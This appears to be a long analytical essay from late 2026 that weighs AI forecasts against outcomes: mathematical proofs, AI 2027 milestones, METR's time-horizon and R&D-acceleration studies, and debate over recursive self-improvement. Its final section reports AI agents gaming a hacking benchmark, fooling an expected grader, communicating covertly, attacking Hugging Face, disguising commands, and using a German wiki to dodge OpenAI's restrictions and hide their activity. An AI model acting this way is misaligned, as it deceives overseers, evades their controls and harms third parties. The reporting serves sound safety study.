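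Luu's list is not a random sample. Luu also clearly lost patience with the material and expects the review to contain errors. A reader has already corrected one, about which OpenAI model a prediction referred to. But predictions that missed by a factor of six would still be wrong after corrections of that size.

Zitron's financial worry may still prove right in a milder form. Tsai quotes a reader who thinks OpenAI and Anthropic will not earn enough to pay for their commitments, because programmers, their heaviest users, will move much of their work to cheaper models. Luu answers that a bankruptcy would change who gets rich but not what existing models can do.

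### The mathematics of 2026

Marcus's predictions test capability criticism better than Zitron's do, because Marcus says which mechanism will fail and why. In his 2023 article on multiplication, he argued that language models alone would keep failing at it but might succeed as part of a hybrid system. Mathematics has since become the field where AI has advanced most visibly.

In June 2026, the best AI model still fell short of top mathematicians on First Proof, a set of previously unseen problems. It scored 6 out of 10, according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), published in *Nature*. In early August, OpenAI announced that it had solved ten major problems. Timothy Gowers wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that he had not necessarily expected to see one of them solved in his lifetime.

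Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, still doubted that language models were better than everyone at every part of mathematics. He reasoned that they work so fast that, if they were, they would be producing many more results. He also noticed that nearly all their most famous successes were counterexamples, single objects that break a supposed rule. Proving that a rule always holds usually takes a different kind of work. His remarks soon became outdated, as he had expected.

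On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) tallied in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI said that it had fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, and 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which is normal at the frontier of mathematics.

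On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with deep consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a group of independent mathematicians confirmed the next day, using several proof-checking programs, that every step is valid. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that a dinner companion asked him the evening before the announcement whether such a proof was still several years away. He says he answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

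Very few people predicted how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize, was about 2054. OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, but Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

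That prediction was clearly wrong, but Marcus has a stronger case about how AI succeeded. On October 7, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that OpenAI had not explained its method or said how often the system failed. Without this information, he wrote, nobody could tell whether the system was a step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean with no value outside mathematics. Leech and colleagues soon supplied a failure rate. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, which means it produced a result on roughly 9% and a full solution on about 6%. But OpenAI published its prompts for only ten proofs, so most of Marcus's complaint about method stands.

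Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" when it appeared. He also pointed out in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) that Alpöge had guided the work for months and that current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge and Claude also relied on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people wrote over several years, and medicine, business and robotics have nothing like it. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help more in mathematics than elsewhere.

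This is a strong reply to anyone who says AI proved the Riemann hypothesis by itself, but a weaker argument for a general limit on what AI can do. The October results each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. No mathematician could have spent months steering a model through each of 4,000 problems.

Marcus's 2023 claim therefore holds in its narrow form, since he recommended hybrid systems and a language model combined with Lean is one. But Lean only rejects faulty steps, and the language model still has to propose good ones. Anyone who concluded from the multiplication article that language models would contribute little to original mathematics was badly wrong.

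Marcus compares the Riemann proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which amazed people but led to little outside chess. The comparison is imperfect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the models behind Claude also write programs, operate websites and answer questions about tax. Marcus's overall record is better than his record on mathematics. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, by davegoldblatt, describes a check of 2,218 claims from Marcus's newsletter against the evidence up to March 2026, before the summer's proofs. His claims about specific technical faults held up best.

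Some philosophers deny that these results count as proofs. Silvia De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight, and 17 million lines of code do not meet that definition. The objection does not apply to every AI proof, since human experts have unpacked AI's earlier proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). It also concerns what the proofs are worth to mathematicians and does not make the system that wrote them any less capable. A risk researcher would add that people will struggle to supervise work they cannot follow.

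### The milestones of *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated a pace for each quantity they had predicted in the *AI 2027* scenario. A pace of 1 means the quantity changed as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast.

| What *AI 2027* predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
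| OpenAI revenue at a rate of $18 billion a year in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion for the leading company by June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October 2025 |
| AI assistants on sale in 2025 that struggle to find wide use | Correct, in the authors' judgment |
| Revenue at a rate of $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026 | About $65 billion, at Anthropic |

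In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall AI progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%. A year of the scenario takes about 18 months at 65% and 15 months at 80%. By November, the team thought that one important quantity, how much AI speeds up AI research, was five months ahead of the scenario (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

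People should be cautious about forecasters who grade their own work, but in one respect these forecasters graded themselves strictly. They averaged the results by category, which gave about 65% in February, while a plain average of the individual predictions would have given 75%. They also disclosed an error in a graph they had published with the scenario, which showed how long a task AI programmers could handle. Progress ran at 66% of the pace predicted in that graph, but at 104% of the pace in the curve their model should have produced. Readers in 2025 saw only the published graph, so 66% is the fairer grade for what the team told the public.

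AI 2027 has nonetheless done better than most forecasts. Todd compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of results and found that nearly all had been too slow, including those of superforecasters, the people who do best at predicting world events. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, has long argued that strong AGI may come soon and so has a stake in this conclusion, but also gives other examples of forecasts that were too slow. One was that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, when it had already scored 94% by September.

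In a survey on AI in 2025, forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. They expected a top score of 88% by the end of the year, and the best model got 81%. The results are also weaker evidence about strong AGI than they seem. As Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out, someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to take a long time, because they doubt that the benchmarks measure progress towards it.

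Some bolder predictions failed. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. They did not, though a later OpenAI model solved one nine months afterwards. *Situational Awareness*, a two-year scorecard of the 2024 forecast of that name, found that AI had met the forecast's benchmarks. It does not give the forecast credit for predicting a "shocking qualitative leap", because people had not experienced the change as sudden.

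These grades don't cover the predictions in *AI 2027* that frighten people. Lifland and Kokotajlo were nearly right about OpenAI's revenue, but that is weak evidence that a later AI system would have the wrong aims or could overpower its owners.

### The joint essay's forecasts

The essay in Asterisk is an unusually good test because Narayanan and Kapoor signed the same forecasts as the *AI 2027* team in November 2025. If one of these forecasts fails, both sides will have been wrong.

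| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| By 2027 or 2028, one AI system may match expert humans on existing benchmarks, perhaps including ARC-AGI-3. | Almost met on ARC-AGI-3, at least a year early |
| In early 2029, AI will probably still be unable to discover new science independently. | Wrong for mathematics, undecided elsewhere |
| In early 2029, people will probably still do most jobs. | Holding so far |
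| At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably. | Not yet due |

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and goals by trial and error. When ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, launched the full test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored below 1%. Eight months later, Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, and ARC Prize verified the result. The model used a set-up adapted to OpenAI's systems. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

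The difference matters because the essay's forecast was about a single system that needed no tuning for each task. By that standard, the benchmark is not quite finished. The essay called the result only "possible", so its forecast could hardly have failed, but its dates suggest that slower progress was expected.

Narayanan and Kapoor added that these benchmarks are poor measures of the abilities they are meant to test. That warning has held up well. GPT-6.2 Astra's score depended heavily on the set-up, and even the best model in Anthropic's November comparison scored below 50% on writing code that a project's maintainer would accept.

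Whether the forecast about new science has failed depends on the word "independently". The Riemann proof doesn't refute it, because the proof took months of guidance from Alpöge. OpenAI's October results are stronger evidence against it. People chose and stated the problems, but human researchers also often work on problems posed by someone else and still get credit for their discoveries. A model that takes an open problem and returns a correct proof in a few hours has, on any ordinary reading, discovered new mathematics. The forecast failed in mathematics more than two years before its date, and Kokotajlo's team, Narayanan and Kapoor were all wrong about it.

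The six could answer that by "science" they meant chemistry or biology, where a researcher has to choose questions, run experiments and interpret messy results. If so, the forecast has not yet been settled. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) adds that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He thinks practical use is the wrong test, since people tend to find uses for new mathematical ideas only after they have understood them.

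### Longer tasks

Proofs show what AI can do at its best. METR's time horizon is an attempt to follow its ability at ordinary technical work, most of it in software. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that a model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t* is

*P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)*

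where *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* describes how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half. The horizon therefore measures the length of the task in human time. It isn't the length of time for which a model can run.

The best models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The models also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, and they are improving at work that is hard to score.

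The formula also shows that a model with a long horizon can be unreliable on much shorter tasks. If *β* is 1 and *h* is 27 hours, the model reaches 80% success only on tasks of up to about 7 hours, and 99% only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes. The value of *β* is invented, and such a curve is not trustworthy near its ends, but an employer who needs 99% reliability and a researcher who quotes 27 hours could be describing the same model. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, and these have grown quickly. According to Todd, most forecasters expected a three-hour horizon at that level by the end of 2026, and AI reached it in April.

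Some people who do not think AI is weak also doubt the measure. Luu is certain that models have improved but considers METR's benchmark misleading. Lifland and colleagues use it in their forecasts but say it is unclear what horizon, if any, would let a company do without human programmers.

### What the work is worth

METR has also tested whether AI helps programmers in practice. In its first trial, published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Capability critics have cited this result ever since, and it remains a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

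The claim that AI slows programmers down, like many claims from early 2025, is now out of date. Lifland and colleagues report that METR's update in February 2026 found that AI made developers 4–20% faster. METR thinks these figures are too low, because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to join a study that would sometimes forbid it. But the measured gain is still small compared with what the time horizons might lead someone to expect.

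In the wider economy the effect is smaller again. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year before, at the low end of its range over the past two years. Axios reported that the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, helped by investment in AI. This shows that companies are spending heavily to build AI, but not that their customers get more done with it. Todd, who thinks almost everyone underestimated AI, agrees that it has not yet had large effects on economic growth or employment.

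A rough calculation shows why nobody should have expected more by now. Todd reports that people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%. Suppose that those tasks take up 5.7% of working time and that AI makes people 1.2 times as fast at them, the top of METR's range. The share of all working time saved is

*0.057 × (1 − 1/1.2) ≈ 0.0095*

or just under 1%. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT appeared, this would add about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. The ordinary ups and downs of the figures would easily hide it.

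The companies' revenue, by contrast, suggests that customers find AI useful, since they would hardly pay $100 billion a year for it otherwise, but it doesn't prove a return. The reader Tsai quotes says that much of the use of AI in companies is pushed by managers who don't understand it, so that they can call themselves "AI-first". Marcus argues that AI is neither trustworthy enough for many uses nor profitable enough to justify the investment. These claims fit the evidence much better than Zitron's claim that the models have not improved.

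### The cost of checking

The cost of checking an answer explains much of the distance between the proofs and the productivity figures. Suppose a task takes a person *T* minutes. An AI system attempts it first and gets it right with probability *p*, and the person spends *c* minutes checking the answer. If it is wrong, the person does the task from the beginning. The average time saved is

*pT − c*

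If a model has a 90% chance of getting an hour-long task right and its work takes 10 minutes to check, the person saves 44 minutes on average. If the chance is 50% and checking takes 35 minutes, the person spends 5 minutes more on average than they would doing the task alone. A better model is right more often, but its work may take just as long to check, or even longer if mistakes become rarer and harder to spot.

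In formal mathematics *c* is close to zero because Lean does the checking, so a low success rate is no obstacle. OpenAI's model got a result on only about 9% of its problems, a rate that would be unacceptable in an office assistant. But if each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, between $100 and $1,000, OpenAI paid roughly $1,000 to $11,000 for each result, which is very cheap for an open problem in mathematics. Where no complete Lean proof exists, as with more than half of the October results, mathematicians have to do the checking.

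Most paid work has no equivalent of Lean. Jeremy Kahn, whom Marcus quotes, observes that solving the Riemann hypothesis does not help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a company's tax return. A lawyer has to read a contract closely to check it, and a mistake may not come to light for years. The client also wants someone to hold responsible if the contract is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will spread slowly is strongest for jobs like these, and the results of 2026 have not weakened it much.

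The same reasoning is not reassuring about dangerous tasks that are easy to check, such as breaking into a computer. Much of AI research is also quick to check, because a company can try a new training method on a small model and see within days whether scores improve.

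## Whether AI can speed up its own development

Because so much AI research is quick to check, AI companies have good reason to automate it. Salvaggio recounts that in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This loop, in which machines design better machines, is now called recursive self-improvement, a term Yudkowsky popularised. It is now the most important point of disagreement between risk researchers and people who expect AI to remain a normal technology. Society may have only months to adapt if the loop runs quickly, but otherwise Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow diffusion still mostly holds.

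### The steps of the loop

To improve a model, researchers choose an idea, write code to try it, run an experiment and decide from the result what to try next. Once enough ideas have worked, the company trains a new model that uses them. This process becomes a feedback loop when the new model does this research better or faster than the old one did.

Within AI development, AI has made the most progress in writing code. In May 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. Models can also run many experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results when given the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum fifteen months later.

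Models are weaker at choosing what to do. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Claude improved quickly, but choosing the next step in a project is easier than deciding whether the project is worth doing.

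Even a closed loop does not have to accelerate. Suppose each generation of AI does research *s* times as fast as the one before, but the next improvement takes *d* times as much work, because researchers have already used the easier ideas. The time between generations then changes by a factor of

*d / s*

In an invented example, the first generation takes 12 months and *s* is 2. If *d* is 1.5, the next two generations take 9 months and just under 7. If *d* is 2.5, they take 15 months and almost 19. In both cases AI doubles the speed of research with each generation, but progress accelerates only if *s* is larger than *d*.

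### One slow step

A step that AI cannot speed up limits the gain from all the others. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *k* times faster, the whole becomes

*1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)*

times faster. Imagine a project that takes 100 days. AI does 80 days' worth of coding and analysis ten times faster, in 8 days, but the other 20 days go on waiting for a training run and deciding what the results mean. The project now takes 28 days, so it is about 3.6 times faster, not ten. If the AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days and the gain could never exceed a factor of five.

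People's attention already limits what Anthropic gets out of its AI agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so they build tools to monitor the agents instead.

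The limit also makes it hard to interpret figures about code. Anthropic reported that in spring 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. Instant coding would then at most double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. The amount of code rose eightfold, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He assumed that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree. A comment on Kwa's note suggests that teams may instead be testing more ideas than before but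 finding good ones about as often.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from mid-August to late October. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, including data on unreleased models.

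METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

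METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest reading, progress is now running at 2 times its old pace and would be running at about 1.2 times without AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

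Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it also fits a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos models plus a milder acceleration, to 1.63 times the earlier slope.

Readers cannot check the most important part of the assessment because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing this evidence could help competitors. It also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

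Salvaggio says Anthropic commissioned the assessment. Anthropic did invite METR and gave it free use of its models, but METR does not accept payment for such work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Mowshowitz writes that METR's team did not expect to find much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

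In this case Anthropic's public claim was also more modest than its private one. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document called it plausible that the factor exceeded 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. A doubling due to AI is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said it was plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold.

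### Delegated tasks and faster progress

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, includes a chart of how much AI research Claude does. The chart uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where people work without AI, to level 5, where AI works with no human involvement. At level 4, the AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises.

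Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but worked with full autonomy in none of it. To produce these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from records such as Slack messages and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated Claude's level of involvement. If Claude overestimates its own contribution, it could distort the figures at both of these last two steps.

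Narayanan welcomed the chart but thought people were reading far too much into it. In his reply, he distinguished six things: delegating a task, automating it, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. An engineer who asks an agent for a program and then reviews it has delegated a task without automating it. A company could even automate every task on its list while people still decided what went on the list.

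Narayanan's precedent is software engineering. A year earlier, many people had hoped or feared that once AI wrote nearly all the code, software output would increase enormously and engineers would be obsolete. Many teams have since reached that point, and neither has happened. He says these teams release software somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether its users are better off, and the teams have new trouble with code quality, maintenance and burnout. He expects the same in AI research as level 4 approaches 100%. He thinks AI will do any task people understand well enough to specify, and people will do the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks.

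Narayanan adds that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, because researchers who use similar models may end up with similar ideas.

Narayanan wrote this before METR published its assessment, which counts against part of his argument. Software users may not have gained much from AI-written code, but Anthropic's models did improve faster. He can still answer that METR measured progress mainly with benchmarks, and that real progress becomes clear only in retrospect. The empty level 5 doesn't support him much, because AI could speed up research substantially, and dangerously, before it automates all of it, as METR (2026) noted in a May review of an earlier Anthropic report.

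Narayanan counts on human oversight to keep AI research under control, but some of that oversight is already thinly staffed. IT之家 reports that each week Anthropic's software flags about 100,000 records of agents' completed work for closer inspection and passes about 50 of the most serious to a person.

### What the "self" is

Salvaggio criticizes the idea of recursive self-improvement itself. He accepts that training on checkable problems has made models much better at coding and mathematics. But he argues that these gains do not show progress in the other abilities a model would need to improve itself, and METR's benchmarks mostly test checkable problems too.

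Salvaggio then asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. An AI company's research involves many people and programs, and each automated loop replaces a specific human judgment with a specific signal, such as a test score. A model that can use a signal to write better code may not be able to detect when that signal stops being useful. Salvaggio compares a fully closed loop to a microphone next to its own loudspeaker, which soon produces only a howl. Copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas, so the loop needs variety from outside.

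His best evidence is an experiment from summer 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design and run a study and interpret the results, and the papers' human authors then graded the agents' work. The agents could do the engineering but failed badly at the rest. They did not respond to feedback, and they continued with approaches that had plainly failed instead of starting again.

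This bears on the part of the loop where AI is weakest. It is less useful as a forecast, because developers may soon fix such weaknesses. Narayanan, whose team has also studied agents doing open-ended research, leaves them out of his own argument for that reason. The microphone comparison is also imperfect, because new information can enter the loop. When a company trains a small model with a new method, the result can differ from what anyone predicted, including the AI that proposed the method. The danger Salvaggio describes is greatest when the only judge of an idea is another copy of the same model.

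### Computing power and data

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, questions on economic grounds how much AI can speed up its own development. A bakery that hires ten times as many bakers but keeps its one oven will not bake ten times as much bread. AI research likewise needs real-world data and computing power for experiments, as well as researchers. In his November debate with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, Erdil said their main disagreement was over a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed, but better AI uses them so much more efficiently that ten years of progress might happen in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance in the next three years because he thinks the evidence does not justify a higher estimate.

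Erdil does not think AI is weak. He expects that within a year it will be able to beat any video game on Steam (a large online game shop) and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median date for full automation is 2040. A section of his earlier interview with Patel was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", so his forecast seems to have moved much closer to Kokotajlo's.

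Matthew Barnett, who co-founded a company that aims to automate work, shares the doubt and also points to shortages of data and computing power, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Anthropic accepts that computing power would remain a limit. In its scenario for full self-improvement, which The Decoder describes, computing power alone limits the pace.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of Erdil's scenario above 50%. He thinks that once AI research is fully automated, weaknesses such as models' need for huge amounts of data will "melt away relatively quickly" as progress speeds up. This answer is partly circular, since the need for data is one of the things that might prevent the speed-up. It works only if automated researchers can find more efficient ways to learn with the data and computing power they already have. Christiano goes further, arguing in his interview with Patel that even an AI system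 trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have very little chance of matching or controlling.

### How much a doubling implies

Cotra (2026) gives the strongest answer to the bottleneck argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She argues that a doubling is more impressive than it sounds because it happened despite the bottlenecks. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

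Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to account for half of the progress. If progress doubles while computing power grows at its old rate, methods must be improving three times as fast:

*0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2*

Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that the rate of discovery depends on the square root of each. Tripling that rate with the same computing power would therefore require researchers to work nine (3²) times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of about four to nine. She then raises her estimate to roughly ten because researchers have already used up the easier ideas, and compares this to every researcher at Anthropic living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

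Anthropic's staff informally estimate a factor of about 12, which fits. But in its May review, METR judged a similar staff survey weak evidence, partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately. People may also mean different things by a gain. In another survey that month, METR (2026) asked separately how much faster AI made people's tasks and how much more valuable it made their output.

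Cotra's result depends heavily on the doubling. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the same assumptions imply that methods are improving 1.8 times as fast and researchers are working a little over three times as fast, even if the whole speedup is due to AI. A tenfold gain is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's chart. By the bottleneck formula, researchers can be ten times as fast only if the work that AI does not speed up used to take no more than a tenth of their time. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, they would be only 1.35 times as fast. Cotra can be right only if AI also greatly speeds up the much larger share of work that it does with people.

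Cotra's calculation weakens the claim that bottlenecks will prevent any large acceleration, because it suggests that AI may already have overcome some of them. It does not show that the acceleration will continue. Anthropic is hiring at roughly its old rate while new ideas get harder to find, so by Cotra's account AI must help more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. She expects AI to do so and thinks the gains could compound very quickly, but she calls the extrapolation to superintelligence within a year "naive".

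Todd has instead extrapolated Anthropic's chart. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's estimate that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. But the tasks people have not yet handed over are probably the hardest for AI, so the line may flatten.

### Observations that would favour each side

| Observation | Whom it would favour |
|---|---|
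| A company stops having people choose its experiments, and its models improve as fast as before or faster. | Risk researchers |
| Claude leads nearly all the work on Anthropic's chart, but progress is no faster than in 2026. | Narayanan |
| Growth in computing power slows, but progress stays at twice its old pace or more. | Risk researchers |
| Agents mostly wait for chips, and the companies with the most chips pull ahead. | Erdil |
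| AI improves as fast at work that is hard to score as it does at coding. | Risk researchers |
| Agents still cling to failed approaches after several more generations of models. | Salvaggio |
| New models cannot do unfamiliar jobs until they have learned from large amounts of workplace data. | Narayanan and Kapoor, and Erdil |

The most direct test would be to remove people from a step of AI development, but outsiders may not see the result, though Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its own risk staff have. The test may also not happen soon. In a passage Narayanan quotes, OpenAI wrote in September that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening yet and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely".

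A slowdown would also be hard to interpret. In September, Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly, and Anthropic expects its published figures to change if companies coordinate to do so. If progress then slowed, the slowdown would not show that ideas, chips or data had run short.

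## Two readings of the failures of 2026

Forecasts about self-improvement concern systems that may exist in a year or two, but the critics and the researchers who fear a catastrophe both cite failures of existing systems in 2026 as evidence. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers and used a German website to help one another cheat in tests. In Iran, American missiles hit a school after mistakes that press reports link partly to over-reliance on AI.

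### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each task describes a known weakness in a program, and the agent has to exploit it and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation.

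Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later examined the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

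The agents already had the answers that many press accounts said they were trying to steal. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the hacking. However, the paper describing the benchmark had led them to expect a grading program that would read the record of their work and fail any agent that got the flag this way. They spent most of their effort on ways to fool this program, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the agents could have handed in their flags and passed.

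The agents also divided up the work. One agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the group useful information. In about 7% of the records, an agent had disguised one command as another. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones.

The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, agreed with the investigators on the seven questions they would answer, and could remove any information that was not already public. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and so much text to read that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. OpenAI had shut down the unreleased prototype that it says mainly drove the incident, so the investigators could not question it. They also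 admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected how they drafted the report. Their account of what the agents did is therefore stronger than any explanation of why the model was inclined to do it.

### The German wiki

The other incident began in May, but the public did not hear of it until September 4. Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents used the site to share tips on cheating, getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they were doing. When the site's moderator started deleting pages in June, the agents made backups and told one another where to find them. About half of the agents used names that suggested a link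 to OpenAI.

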